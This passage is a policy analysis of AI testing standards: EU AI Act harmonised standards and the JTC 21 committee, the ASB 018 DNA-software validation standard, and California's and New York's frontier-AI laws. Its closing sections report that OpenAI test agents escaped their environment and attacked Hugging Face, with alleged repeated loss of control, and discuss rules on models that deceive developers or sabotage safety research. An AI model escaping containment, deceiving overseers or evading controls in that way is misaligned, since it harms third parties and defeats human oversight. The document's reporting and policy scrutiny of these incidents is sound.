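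Under the Commission's criteria, a harmonised standard should set requirements for a product's design and properties, rather than for the company that makes it. EN 18286 instead sets requirements for the company, presumably because Article 17 does.

An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, had existed since 2023, and adopting it would have saved time. The Commission ruled it unsuitable for Article 17, which suggests that the Commission's review of standards is more than a formality. One reason was that ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects applicants from one ethnic group may pose little risk to the company's objectives if nobody notices, but the applicants are harmed either way. Organisations using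 ISO/IEC 42001 are also expected to consider effects on individuals, but the Commission concluded that the standard's overall aim was too different from the Act's.

### Which providers may assess themselves

Most providers of high-risk systems can check their own compliance, but the rules depend on the type of system.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as marking exams, sorting job applications and assessing credit | The provider, whether or not it follows a harmonised standard |
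| Biometrics: remote identification, categorising people, recognising emotions | The provider may do it if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise an outside body |
| AI in products under existing EU safety laws, such as toys and lifts | Whoever the product law requires |

Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards. A manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if it has also applied standards or Commission specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for the AI system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, confirms this condition. It adds that a manufacturer doesn't need an outside assessment merely because its product contains high-risk AI.

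A missing standard therefore affects providers differently. Without one, a company selling emotion-recognition software has to pay an outside body to assess the software, while a company selling hiring software can still do its own assessment and has more freedom in deciding what to test.

### Who sits on JTC 21

In a January 2025 report, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21. It classified 54 as representing companies and 24 consultancies, together 55% of the members, according to Euronews (2025). Almost a quarter of those represented US companies, including four people each from Microsoft and IBM. Only 9% came from civil society.

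The Commission instead cites the results of a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group sent out in March 2025, which show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

The two counts may differ mainly in how they treat consultants. If the 24 consultants in the Observatory's count described themselves as independent in the questionnaire, companies would hold 54 of the 143 places, or 38%, and everyone else would hold 62%. Outsiders can't easily tell which label is fairer without knowing who the consultants' clients are, and the Observatory has asked for them to disclose this.

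Both counts are also hard to check. JTC 21's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, so the Observatory must have found the experts' employers some other way. The questionnaire results are on the same platform, which requires a login, and they may not represent members who didn't respond.

Even an accurate count would measure influence imperfectly, since the national bodies hold the final vote. It also wouldn't show how much time each expert can spend on drafting, and a large company can more easily pay an engineer to attend every meeting than a charity.

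The Commission defends the committee's make-up on the grounds that writing technical specifications requires industry expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also points out that four EU-funded organisations represent other interests:

- Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. It receives an average of €1.65 million a year from the EU.
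- ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group and receives €1.37 million.
- The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness and receives €366,000.
- ECOS, an environmental coalition, mostly monitors the AI work and receives €833,000.

These grants cover standards on all subjects, not just AI. The Commission acknowledges that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

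Standards bodies' expertise is a strong reason to let them decide how to measure whether a system still works when its inputs change slightly, but a weaker reason to let them decide how many borderline students an exam system may wrongly fail. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, argued that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. Giving seats to consumer groups and trade unions helps, but a technical committee working by consensus is still an odd place to decide how much discrimination or error the public should accept.

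Capture would be harder to trace here than in New York, where DCWP's drafts and the comments on them were public. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should not leave the bodies involved, so outsiders can read the draft released for comment but can't see who asked for a particular wording.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry and two court judgments

In May 2025 the Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, and for the agendas and minutes of the working group that Small Business Standards leads. The Commission replied that it had no documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the agendas and minutes directly. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and five of the Commission's AI Office staff can log in to the committee's platform.

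That July the Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that the Commission was failing to ensure a transparent, open and accountable process. The Commission had told the Observatory in January that it was "not responsible for the content" the standards bodies produced. The complaint relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice, both about much older kinds of product.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder sued the supplier of crushed stone used beneath a youth centre in Dublin, after a mineral in the stone swelled and cracked the floors. The Irish courts had to decide whether the stone met a harmonised standard. The Court of Justice held that it could interpret the standard, even though a private body had written it, because a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law. It relied partly on the Commission's role in requesting standards, monitoring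 the work and checking the final drafts. But it also held that the standard did not bind the Irish court in deciding whether the supplier had broken its contract.

Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell their standards. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards, because people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

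Under these judgments, the Court of Justice can rule on what a cited AI standard such as EN 18286 requires, and the public has a right of access to it. A small company or a rejected job applicant should not have to buy a standard to find out what the law requires. Private bodies can still write standards, and neither judgment settled what the public may see during drafting.

In its reply, the Commission accepted that it must monitor JTC 21's work in detail, but said it had no power to interfere with the technical content as long as the standards followed EU procedures and matched the Act. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it, so *Public.Resource.Org* doesn't apply to drafts, minutes or membership lists. It also rejected the Observatory's proposal to apply the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, which require members to declare they have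 no conflict of interest. It said such a rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems.

The objection to a ban on conflicts of interest is reasonable, but it is not a reason for the committee to withhold its members' employers. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that the Court had taken no position on whether the public interest might also require disclosing agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

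The European Ombudsman closed the case on November 25, 2026, finding no maladministration. According to the summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to press those bodies for more transparency and made a series of non-binding suggestions. The committee's records therefore remain closed unless CEN and CENELEC agree to open them or a court orders the Commission to release what it has.

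### How the deadline moved

The Commission's 2023 request gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025 to finish the standards, and they missed the deadline. The duties for listed uses, such as hiring and exam marking, were due to start on August 2, 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. By early 2026 the Commission had said it was concerned about the delay and had urged the two bodies to act.

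On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed a package of amendments, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, that would postpone the duties. The duties for listed uses would start six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, and those for products would start after twelve months. If the Commission never confirmed this, the duties would still start on December 2, 2027 for listed uses and August 2, 2028 for products.

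*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, summarised the reactions. Telecoms companies wanted a full year after the standards were in place. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, wanted to keep the link to standards. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, preferred to make the two final dates fixed. The consumer organisation BEUC was concerned about the delay. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses €68 million to €204 million, but it didn't do a separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical.

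Parliament and national governments failed to agree in April 2026 but reached a deal in early May, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They chose the fixed dates. The law firm Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* reports that the governments gave final approval on June 29 and that the regulation took effect on July 27, six days before the duties were originally due to start.

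| Type of system | Original start | Start under the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The adopted text also exempted machinery from most of the Act. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by August 2028.

Under the fixed dates, the duties start either at the same time as they would have under the Commission's proposal or later. If the Commission had confirmed on January 1, 2027 that the standards were ready, the duties for listed uses would have begun that July, five months earlier than they now will. But the fixed dates also remove an incentive to draft slowly. Under the proposal, companies with experts on JTC 21 would have had a reason to prolong the work, since each month of delay could have postponed their own duties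 by a month.

The final text matches what CCIA Europe asked for, and the delay benefits its members, but there are other good explanations. The standards really were late, and the European Union's regulation also cites member states' slowness in setting up the authorities that would enforce the Act as a reason. A fixed date gives everyone more certainty, including the people the Act protects. Showing capture would require evidence that companies deliberately slowed JTC 21's work, which is hard to find because the committee's records are closed.

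### Systems that escape the new dates

The postponement will leave some systems exempt even after December 2027, because the high-risk duties apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the start date. According to the amending regulation, a system qualifies if a single unit is sold before then. A company that sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same version for years without meeting the testing requirements.

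The original Act contained a similar exemption, but the later start gives companies 16 more months to qualify. Frequently updated software may lose the exemption quickly, depending on what regulators count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not they change.

### If the standards are late again

The Act lets the Commission adopt "common specifications", which are technical requirements it writes itself, if the standards bodies refuse a request, deliver late or produce standards that don't adequately protect fundamental rights. Following these specifications gives a provider the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard. A provider that doesn't follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

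In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was not planning to write its own specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It values the consensus that standards bodies achieve, and it would need technical staff to write specifications itself. But a credible threat to do so could have been its best way to hurry JTC 21, and announcing that it had no such plans weakened that threat.

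The other option is guidelines, which the Commission must issue on the requirements for high-risk systems. They are faster to produce, but they don't give a presumption of conformity. A company that follows them has a good argument that it complies, but a regulator or court can still disagree. The amended Act requires guidelines on how its rules fit with product-safety laws by August 1, 2027, four months before the first high-risk duties apply.

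Unlike Colorado's reporting duty for insurers, which is on hold until the state adopts a test, the EU's duties start on a date that doesn't depend on the standards. If JTC 21 hasn't finished its work on accuracy by then, the maker of a new hiring tool will still have to test it. The maker will choose its own metric and threshold, assess the tool against them itself, and keep the records in case a national authority asks to see them.

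## Wording a standard so that compliance requires real testing: DNA analysis software

Even if the EU's standards bodies finish on time, their standards could be as vague as the law they support. American crime laboratories have had a standard for testing DNA analysis software since 2020. A laboratory can arguably comply with it without deciding how many errors are too many, and judges have treated compliance as a sign that the software is reliable.

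### What the software calculates

When police swab a gun, they often pick up DNA from several people. At each DNA location a laboratory examines, a person usually has two variants, one from each parent. The federal appeals judge Bove (2026) explains in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* that three variants at one location could come from two people or from three. Some variants may also not show up at all. Probabilistic genotyping software works through the possible combinations and estimates how well each fits the data.

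The software then compares two explanations of the same data and reports the result as a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(data | the suspect contributed) / P(data | an unknown person contributed instead).

A ratio above 1 supports the first explanation, and a ratio below 1 supports the second. Suppose a gun carries only one person's DNA, and the suspect matches it at a location where one person in ten has the same pair of variants. The ratio is 1/0.1 = 10. Ten such locations, if independent, give a combined ratio of 10¹⁰, or 10 billion. In a mixture, the software might assign only a 40% probability to a contributor having that pair. The ratio there is then 0.4/0.1 = 4, and ten such locations give about a million. Neither figure is the probability that the suspect's DNA is on the gun, which also depends on the other evidence.

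An analyst has to tell the software how many people contributed to the mixture, and a wrong estimate can change the likelihood ratio considerably. Nobody knows for certain who contributed to a crime sample, so laboratories test the software on mixtures they have made from known people's DNA. A false negative is a ratio below 1 for someone who contributed, and a false positive is a ratio above 1 for someone who didn't.

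The software's developer tests it first. But the results also depend on each laboratory's equipment and analysts, so a laboratory must run its own tests, called internal validation, before using the software in criminal cases. One aim is to find out which kinds of sample the software can analyse reliably.

### Five reports that could all pass

The American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS) created the AAFS Standards Board to write forensic standards. The board's *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2020), usually called ASB 018, uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A laboratory's own DNA technical leader, or an equivalent, approves the evidence that the laboratory complies.

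Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, examined what ASB 018 allows. They found five internal validation reports in a voluntary public repository, dated from 2016 to 2024. Two came from New York City's medical examiner, and one each from the Colorado Bureau of Investigation, the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office and the Maryland State Police. All five concerned STRmix, one of the two leading programs. Its makers say laboratories had used it in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide by March 2025.

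The researchers listed every "shall" requirement that applied to internal validation and looked in each report for a passage that could satisfy it. Where the wording was ambiguous, they took the most permissive reading, and all five reports passed.

They then coded the documents by labelling passages by theme and grouping the labels. In the first round, they worked out the aims of the standard and its factsheet and compared them with what the reports described. In the second, they searched the standard for the wording that had allowed the differences. They divided validation into five stages and found that the reports fell short at every one.

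| Stage | Aim of the standard, as the researchers read it | What the reports show |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Test the software together with the analysts who use it | Two laboratories gave the software the true number of contributors |
| Expectations | Define acceptable performance in advance | Reports used words such as "high" and "close" |
| Measurement | Test varied samples, and enough of them | Every laboratory tested accuracy only on one-person samples |
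| Judgement | Decide which results are unacceptable and limit use accordingly | No report called a failure unacceptable |
| Reporting | Let outsiders check and repeat the work | Reports described samples as "varying", often without giving the range |

### "Consider", "address" and "limitations"

Internal validation must "consider the effect of overestimating and underestimating the number of contributors". A separate clause requires it to "address" accuracy, sensitivity (the ability to include true contributors), specificity (the ability to exclude everyone else) and precision. A laboratory can therefore measure error rates using the true number of contributors, then change the number in another experiment and note whether the likelihood ratios rise or fall. Palm Beach and Maryland did roughly this.

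In New York's 2021 report, analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and several false negatives occurred in mixtures where they had underestimated it. An analyst in a real case has only the estimate, so a test that uses the true number could produce error rates that are too low.

The standard also defines validation as showing that a process meets "its predetermined specifications", but no clause requires a laboratory to set any. (Article 9 of the EU's AI Act does require providers to define their thresholds before testing.) In Maryland's tests, the software wrongly included up to 1.3% of non-contributors and wrongly excluded up to 16% of true contributors. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but it had never stated what it expected, so it's hard to know what result would have counted as a failure.

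The standard requires laboratories to perform "sufficient studies", again without giving a number. For sensitivity and specificity, Maryland tested 17 five-person mixtures and New York's 2021 study tested 40. If software handled all 17 correctly, its true failure rate on such mixtures could still be as high as about 16%, using the same 95% upper bound as for Firm A's chatbot. If all 40 were handled correctly, the bound would be about 7%. None of the five reports discusses whether its samples were large enough.

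The most serious gap in ASB 018 is that it doesn't specify what a laboratory must do after finding an error. It describes internal validation as including "the determination of limitations of the system", but doesn't define a limitation or require a laboratory to write one down or stop using the software beyond it. None of the five reports rules out any kind of sample because of the errors it describes.

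New York's first report called its false positives "not a failure of STRmix". Colorado responded to several false negatives by advising analysts to "exhibit caution". New York's second report claimed that a trained analyst would notice and correct certain errors, but the laboratory had not tested this. The report also treated likelihood ratios between 0.001 and 1,000 as inconclusive, which removes weak false positives, but one with a ratio of a million could still reach a jury.

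### How much five reports can show

The five reports show that the wording permits weak validation, for which one example would be enough, but they can't show how common weak validation is. Jin and colleagues estimate that about 100 such reports exist in the United States. The five have similar language and structure, partly because the laboratories used a template from STRmix's developers, so laboratories that use other software may do better or worse.

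Only Maryland claims in its report to comply with ASB 018. Three of the reports predate the standard, so it is a little unfair to fault those laboratories for missing its aims. But if their reports already satisfied it, the standard demanded little that was new.

There is some evidence that it changed practice. According to the Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details*, the state police laboratory in Austin adopted most of ASB 018 in October 2023 and the rest in May 2025. The later provisions dealt with documenting studies and proving conformance, so the delay probably had more to do with paperwork than with testing.

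The finding of compliance also depends on the permissive reading. For "sufficient studies", the researchers accepted any test on at least two samples that captured one source of variation, but an official inspector might demand more. The researchers also had to infer the standard's aims, because the Board had not stated them explicitly. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses, and one, Nathaniel Adams, testified for the defence in the *Anderson* case, but readers can check the quotations and sample sizes against the public reports. The study doesn't show that STRmix gives wrong answers in criminal cases, since software can be reliable even if a laboratory's report fails to demonstrate it.

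### What the drafters turned down

In the first round of public comments, one person warned the drafters that laboratories could conduct studies that met the standard "but are wholly inadequate". The AAFS Standards Board called the comment "non-actionable" because it gave no specifics.

Other commenters made specific requests. One wanted a minimum number of samples, or a rule for deciding how many were enough. The Board replied that no minimum was possible because the number depends on the DNA test, the laboratory's settings and the types of sample. It did not adopt a rule for choosing the number either. It also rejected a specific duty to test mixtures of relatives, who share more variants than strangers do, saying that further requirements would be "overly proscriptive". The Board considered a request for guidance on samples outside the tested range "outside of scope" because it concerned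 how laboratories interpret evidence rather than how they validate software.

In the second round, a commenter argued that laboratories should have to test a range of numbers of contributors, and asked the AAFS Standards Board to change "should" to "shall". The Board agreed, but the next verb was "consider", so the change only required laboratories to consider the problem.

These decisions spared laboratories work, but they are weak evidence of regulatory capture. The published comments are anonymous, and the Board had a reasonable argument against a fixed sample size. The Board also went against industry's interests at least once, when it kept a clause that makes developers test the range of samples likely to occur in casework. A commenter had asked to delete the clause, arguing that a manufacturer should not have to test every type of sample that every laboratory might use.

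### What judges make of compliance

In American federal courts, the judge must decide whether the method behind expert evidence is reliable before a jury hears it. One factor is whether standards govern the method, so a vague standard can help prosecutors even if laboratories change nothing to meet it.

Hunter Anderson was charged with illegally possessing a gun. The state police laboratory found DNA from several people on the gun and could not determine whether any of it was his. Police then sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose program TrueAllele calculated a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. Anderson asked the trial judge to exclude the result.

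In *United States v. Anderson* (2023), Judge Brann refused. On ASB 018, he relied on a document from Cybergenetics that explained, paragraph by paragraph, how TrueAllele complied with the standard. (The company has since published a later version.) One clause requires a laboratory to check its software settings on new data. Brann accepted that Cybergenetics "seemingly" met it by stating that it did "sufficient testing" on "a variety of data sets" before releasing new software. The defence had not refuted this statement, which would have been hard to do because neither the company nor the standard specified how much testing was sufficient.

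In March 2026 the appeals court upheld the decision. Bove called such standards "a hallmark of a reliable methodology" and left the dispute over TrueAllele's compliance to cross-examination at trial. But Anderson had pleaded guilty after losing the motion, so there was no trial, and no jury heard the company cross-examined about its compliance.

The standard was only one of five factors that both courts considered. The others were whether scientists could test TrueAllele, its error rates, the peer-reviewed studies, and its acceptance among forensic scientists. The trial judge also heard witnesses over two days. The courts examined TrueAllele much more closely than the judges in Edelman's study examined many employers' compliance structures. But on the standard itself, the courts mostly accepted the company's account.

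Judges have been stricter when a laboratory had written limits they could enforce. Jin and colleagues cite *United States v. Ortiz* (2024) and *United States v. Johnston* (2025), in which federal courts excluded results because the samples fell outside the range established by the laboratory's own validation. In *United States v. Lewis* (2020), a court admitted some results and excluded others after weighing similar considerations. Such rulings give laboratories a reason to avoid writing limits down, since without them their evidence is less likely to be excluded on this ground.

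### Rewriting one requirement

Lam, Lange and colleagues, who had carried out bias audits under New York City's hiring-software law, offer a useful test for drafters in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024). They write, in a passage that Jin and colleagues quote, that requirements must be "verifiable or observable conditions" that let auditors form "an unambiguous opinion" on whether a system meets them.

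The duty to "consider" wrong estimates of the number of contributors fails this test. An auditor can't observe consideration, and almost any mention of the subject would count. A checkable version might read:

1. Before testing, the laboratory shall record the highest false-positive and false-negative rates it will accept.
2. Its own analysts shall estimate the number of contributors to each test mixture without knowing the true number, and the laboratory shall run the software with their estimates.
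3. For each estimated number of contributors, the laboratory shall publish its limits, the number of comparisons, the errors, and the 95% upper bound on each error rate.
4. The laboratory shall not use the software in criminal cases on mixtures with an estimated number of contributors for which either upper bound exceeds its limit.

The third item groups results by the analysts' estimate of how many people contributed DNA, because nobody knows the true number in a real case. A laboratory that banned five-person mixtures would still accept any that its analysts mistook for four-person mixtures.

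Suppose a laboratory accepts a false-negative rate of 10% and checks one true contributor per mixture. It would need to test at least 29 mixtures in a group without an error, because software with a 10% error rate would have just under a 5% chance (0.9²⁹) of getting them all right. If the laboratory had only 17 mixtures, it would have to make more or stop using the software on that group. False positives are easier to test, since software can compare one mixture with thousands of people known not to have contributed. In one TrueAllele study that Brann describes, researchers compared 100 genotypes with 10,000 random profiles, making a million comparisons.

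An auditor could check each item from dated records and answer yes or no. That doesn't make the requirement good, because a clause requiring tests on two samples would be just as easy to check. New York City's median-based impact ratio is also easy to verify, but it can miss a large disparity among the people an employer interviews.

The rewritten clause also lets a laboratory choose a lenient limit, such as a false-negative rate of 40%, but the laboratory would have to publish the figure, and a defence lawyer could show it to the judge. Publication may not be enough for false positives, because too high a limit could help convict innocent people. There is a good case for a legislature or court to set a maximum.

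### Room for different laboratories

The Board's defence of flexibility has some merit. The Board gave the example of a laboratory that tests a few four-person mixtures and decides not to interpret such mixtures. A fixed minimum would require that laboratory to produce data it would not use. Laboratories also use different DNA tests and receive different kinds of evidence, so a single list of samples would suit some of them badly.

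But this is an argument for letting laboratories choose their own samples and limits, which a standard can do while still requiring them to state their choices. Jin and colleagues agree that the standard's aims don't require a particular error threshold, or that every laboratory test five-person mixtures. The aims do require each laboratory to name the range of samples it intends to analyse and to define acceptable performance specifically enough that a test could show the software falls short.

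*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to AI robustness, which is a system's ability to keep working acceptably when conditions change. For example, the developer of an image classifier would name a minimum accuracy and the kind and severity of noise under which the classifier must achieve it. The test method could vary from one system to another. The researchers derived 43 general requirements for such audits from 74 publications and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were favourable, but nobody has yet shown that the requirements improve real audits.

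Under stricter wording, a small laboratory might not be able to make enough test mixtures to keep analysing complicated samples, and would have to send them elsewhere or leave them unanalysed. Some of the unanalysed samples would have cleared suspects. Whether the stricter wording is worth this loss depends on how often the software is wrong about such samples, which the laboratory would not know without doing the tests.

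The Board started revising ASB 018 in September 2025. According to NIST's *OSAC Standards Bulletin* (2025), the new version will also cover how a laboratory develops and verifies its protocol for using the software in criminal cases. A duty to set limits would fit naturally there. In late November 2026, NIST's *open for comment at OSAC* did not list a draft among its forensic standards.

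## Letting developers define their own tests: laws on the most advanced models

California and New York require each developer of the most advanced AI models to write its own standard, whereas the forensic board wrote one vague standard for every laboratory. The developer must publish a frontier AI framework that states how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and the state can fine it for not following that framework. Illinois's SB 315 takes the same approach, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

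### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties on testing fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Their frameworks must describe how they approach ten subjects, and four of these bear directly on testing:

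- the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they assess them;
- how they review the assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- how they assess the risks of using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

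The other six subjects are technical standards, risk reduction, updates to the framework, the security of unreleased models, incidents and internal governance.

A large developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months, and report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. A developer breaks the law if it fails to publish or report anything required, makes a materially false or misleading statement about these risks, or doesn't follow its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation.

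SB 53 doesn't specify what a test should contain. The developer chooses the thresholds and evaluations and decides which results are acceptable. A company could arguably comply with the provision on outside testing by writing that it uses none.

The developer can also change its framework, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. A company could therefore raise a threshold on March 1, release a model on March 2 that would have failed under the old one, and explain the change at the end of the month.

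### Terms that New York and California dropped

New York's legislature first passed a stricter law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, which would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She wrote that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced most of the text with language close to California's.

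| | California SB 53 | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | Never | January 2027 |
| Developers covered | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Over $100 million spent on computing power to train such models | Same as SB 53 |
| Testing plan | How the developer "approaches" thresholds and assessments | The testing procedure "in detail" | "In detail", how the developer "handles" thresholds and assessments |
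| Test records | No duty | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | No duty |
| Ban on release | None | If release creates an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | None |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Hochul's complaint applies to the ban on release, since nobody had defined an unreasonable risk, but not to the duty to keep repeatable test records. That duty was also removed, although it was one of the more specific provisions in the bill.

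The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the amended Act. The office can write rules and may consider requiring further reports from developers. California has no office with equivalent powers. An earlier version of its SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered, but legislators replaced that power with an annual report of recommendations, according to a California Legislature bill analysis.

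The same amendments removed a requirement that independent audits begin in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. According to a September 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly's privacy committee, the maximum penalty also fell from $10 million to $1 million, and risk assessments of internally used models became confidential. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

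There is a fairly good case that regulatory capture explains why legislators dropped the audit requirement. The changes are traceable, and developers benefited from them. The usual innocent explanation, a shortage of auditors, is weak because an earlier California State Assembly analysis said that legislators had already delayed the audits until 2030 to let the young auditing industry grow. But Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader AI safety bill, SB 1047, the year before, so the sponsors had reason to write one he would sign. Some changes also went against developers. The earlier version counted an incident as catastrophic only if it caused more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and the final version lowered the casualty figure to 50.

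In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final Act gave OpenAI much less than it wanted. It allows a substitute only for incident reporting, and only where the federal requirement is about as strict as the state's or stricter.

### OpenAI interprets its own framework

The first public dispute over SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework called for safeguards to prevent a model from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim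 it violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report it published with the model. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. But OpenAI had no definitive way to measure it, so the company relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts.

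OpenAI had therefore written the threshold, interpreted it, chosen the tests and judged the results. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the criterion "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

If the Attorney General sued, OpenAI's good faith might not be a complete defence. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. A judge could accept the Midas Project's reading of the framework and find a breach. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

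In September the group made a second allegation, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). It said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including assessments of loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models. Anyone can check whether a company has published a document, so this promise is easier to enforce than one that depends on whether a model has long-range autonomy, which is a matter of opinion until there is an agreed test.

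### An attack that SB 53 missed

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 did not cover the incident, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The definitions help explain the gap. A critical safety incident generally has to involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. One clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. An attack on another company's computers that injures nobody and costs much less than $1 billion is hard to fit into these definitions, even if the same agents could have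 done far more damage elsewhere.

California sued OpenAI on November 16 under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older and broader than SB 53. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it was testing, missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and failed to follow its own internal policies. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

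The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by withholding details of the incidents, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). No court has ruled on these allegations, but they suggest a limit to laws built on published plans. The Attorney General needed internal records to learn whether OpenAI had followed its policies, but SB 53 gives the state mostly summaries.

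### Two definitions of help with a biological weapon

SB 53 counts "expert-level assistance" in making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon as a catastrophic risk if it could contribute to enough deaths or damage. OpenAI and Anthropic both published frameworks in 2025 that dealt with this danger. Both worried about people with some technical training but no expertise, yet their definitions and tests differed.

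| | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Meaningful help for novices in creating known biological or chemical threats | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds in making or obtaining weapons and deploying them |
| Compared with | The tools available in 2021 | No year given |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | A subject for research, with no threshold | Same threshold as for biological and chemical weapons |
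| Example of a test | Questions about planning and troubleshooting laboratory work | A trial in which people drafted plans with and without the model |

In Anthropic's trial, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, about 2.5 times the 25% average of those with only ordinary internet resources. Anthropic decided it could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold, and added stronger safeguards. OpenAI made a similar decision about its ChatGPT agent two months later, treating it as "high" risk as a precaution, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

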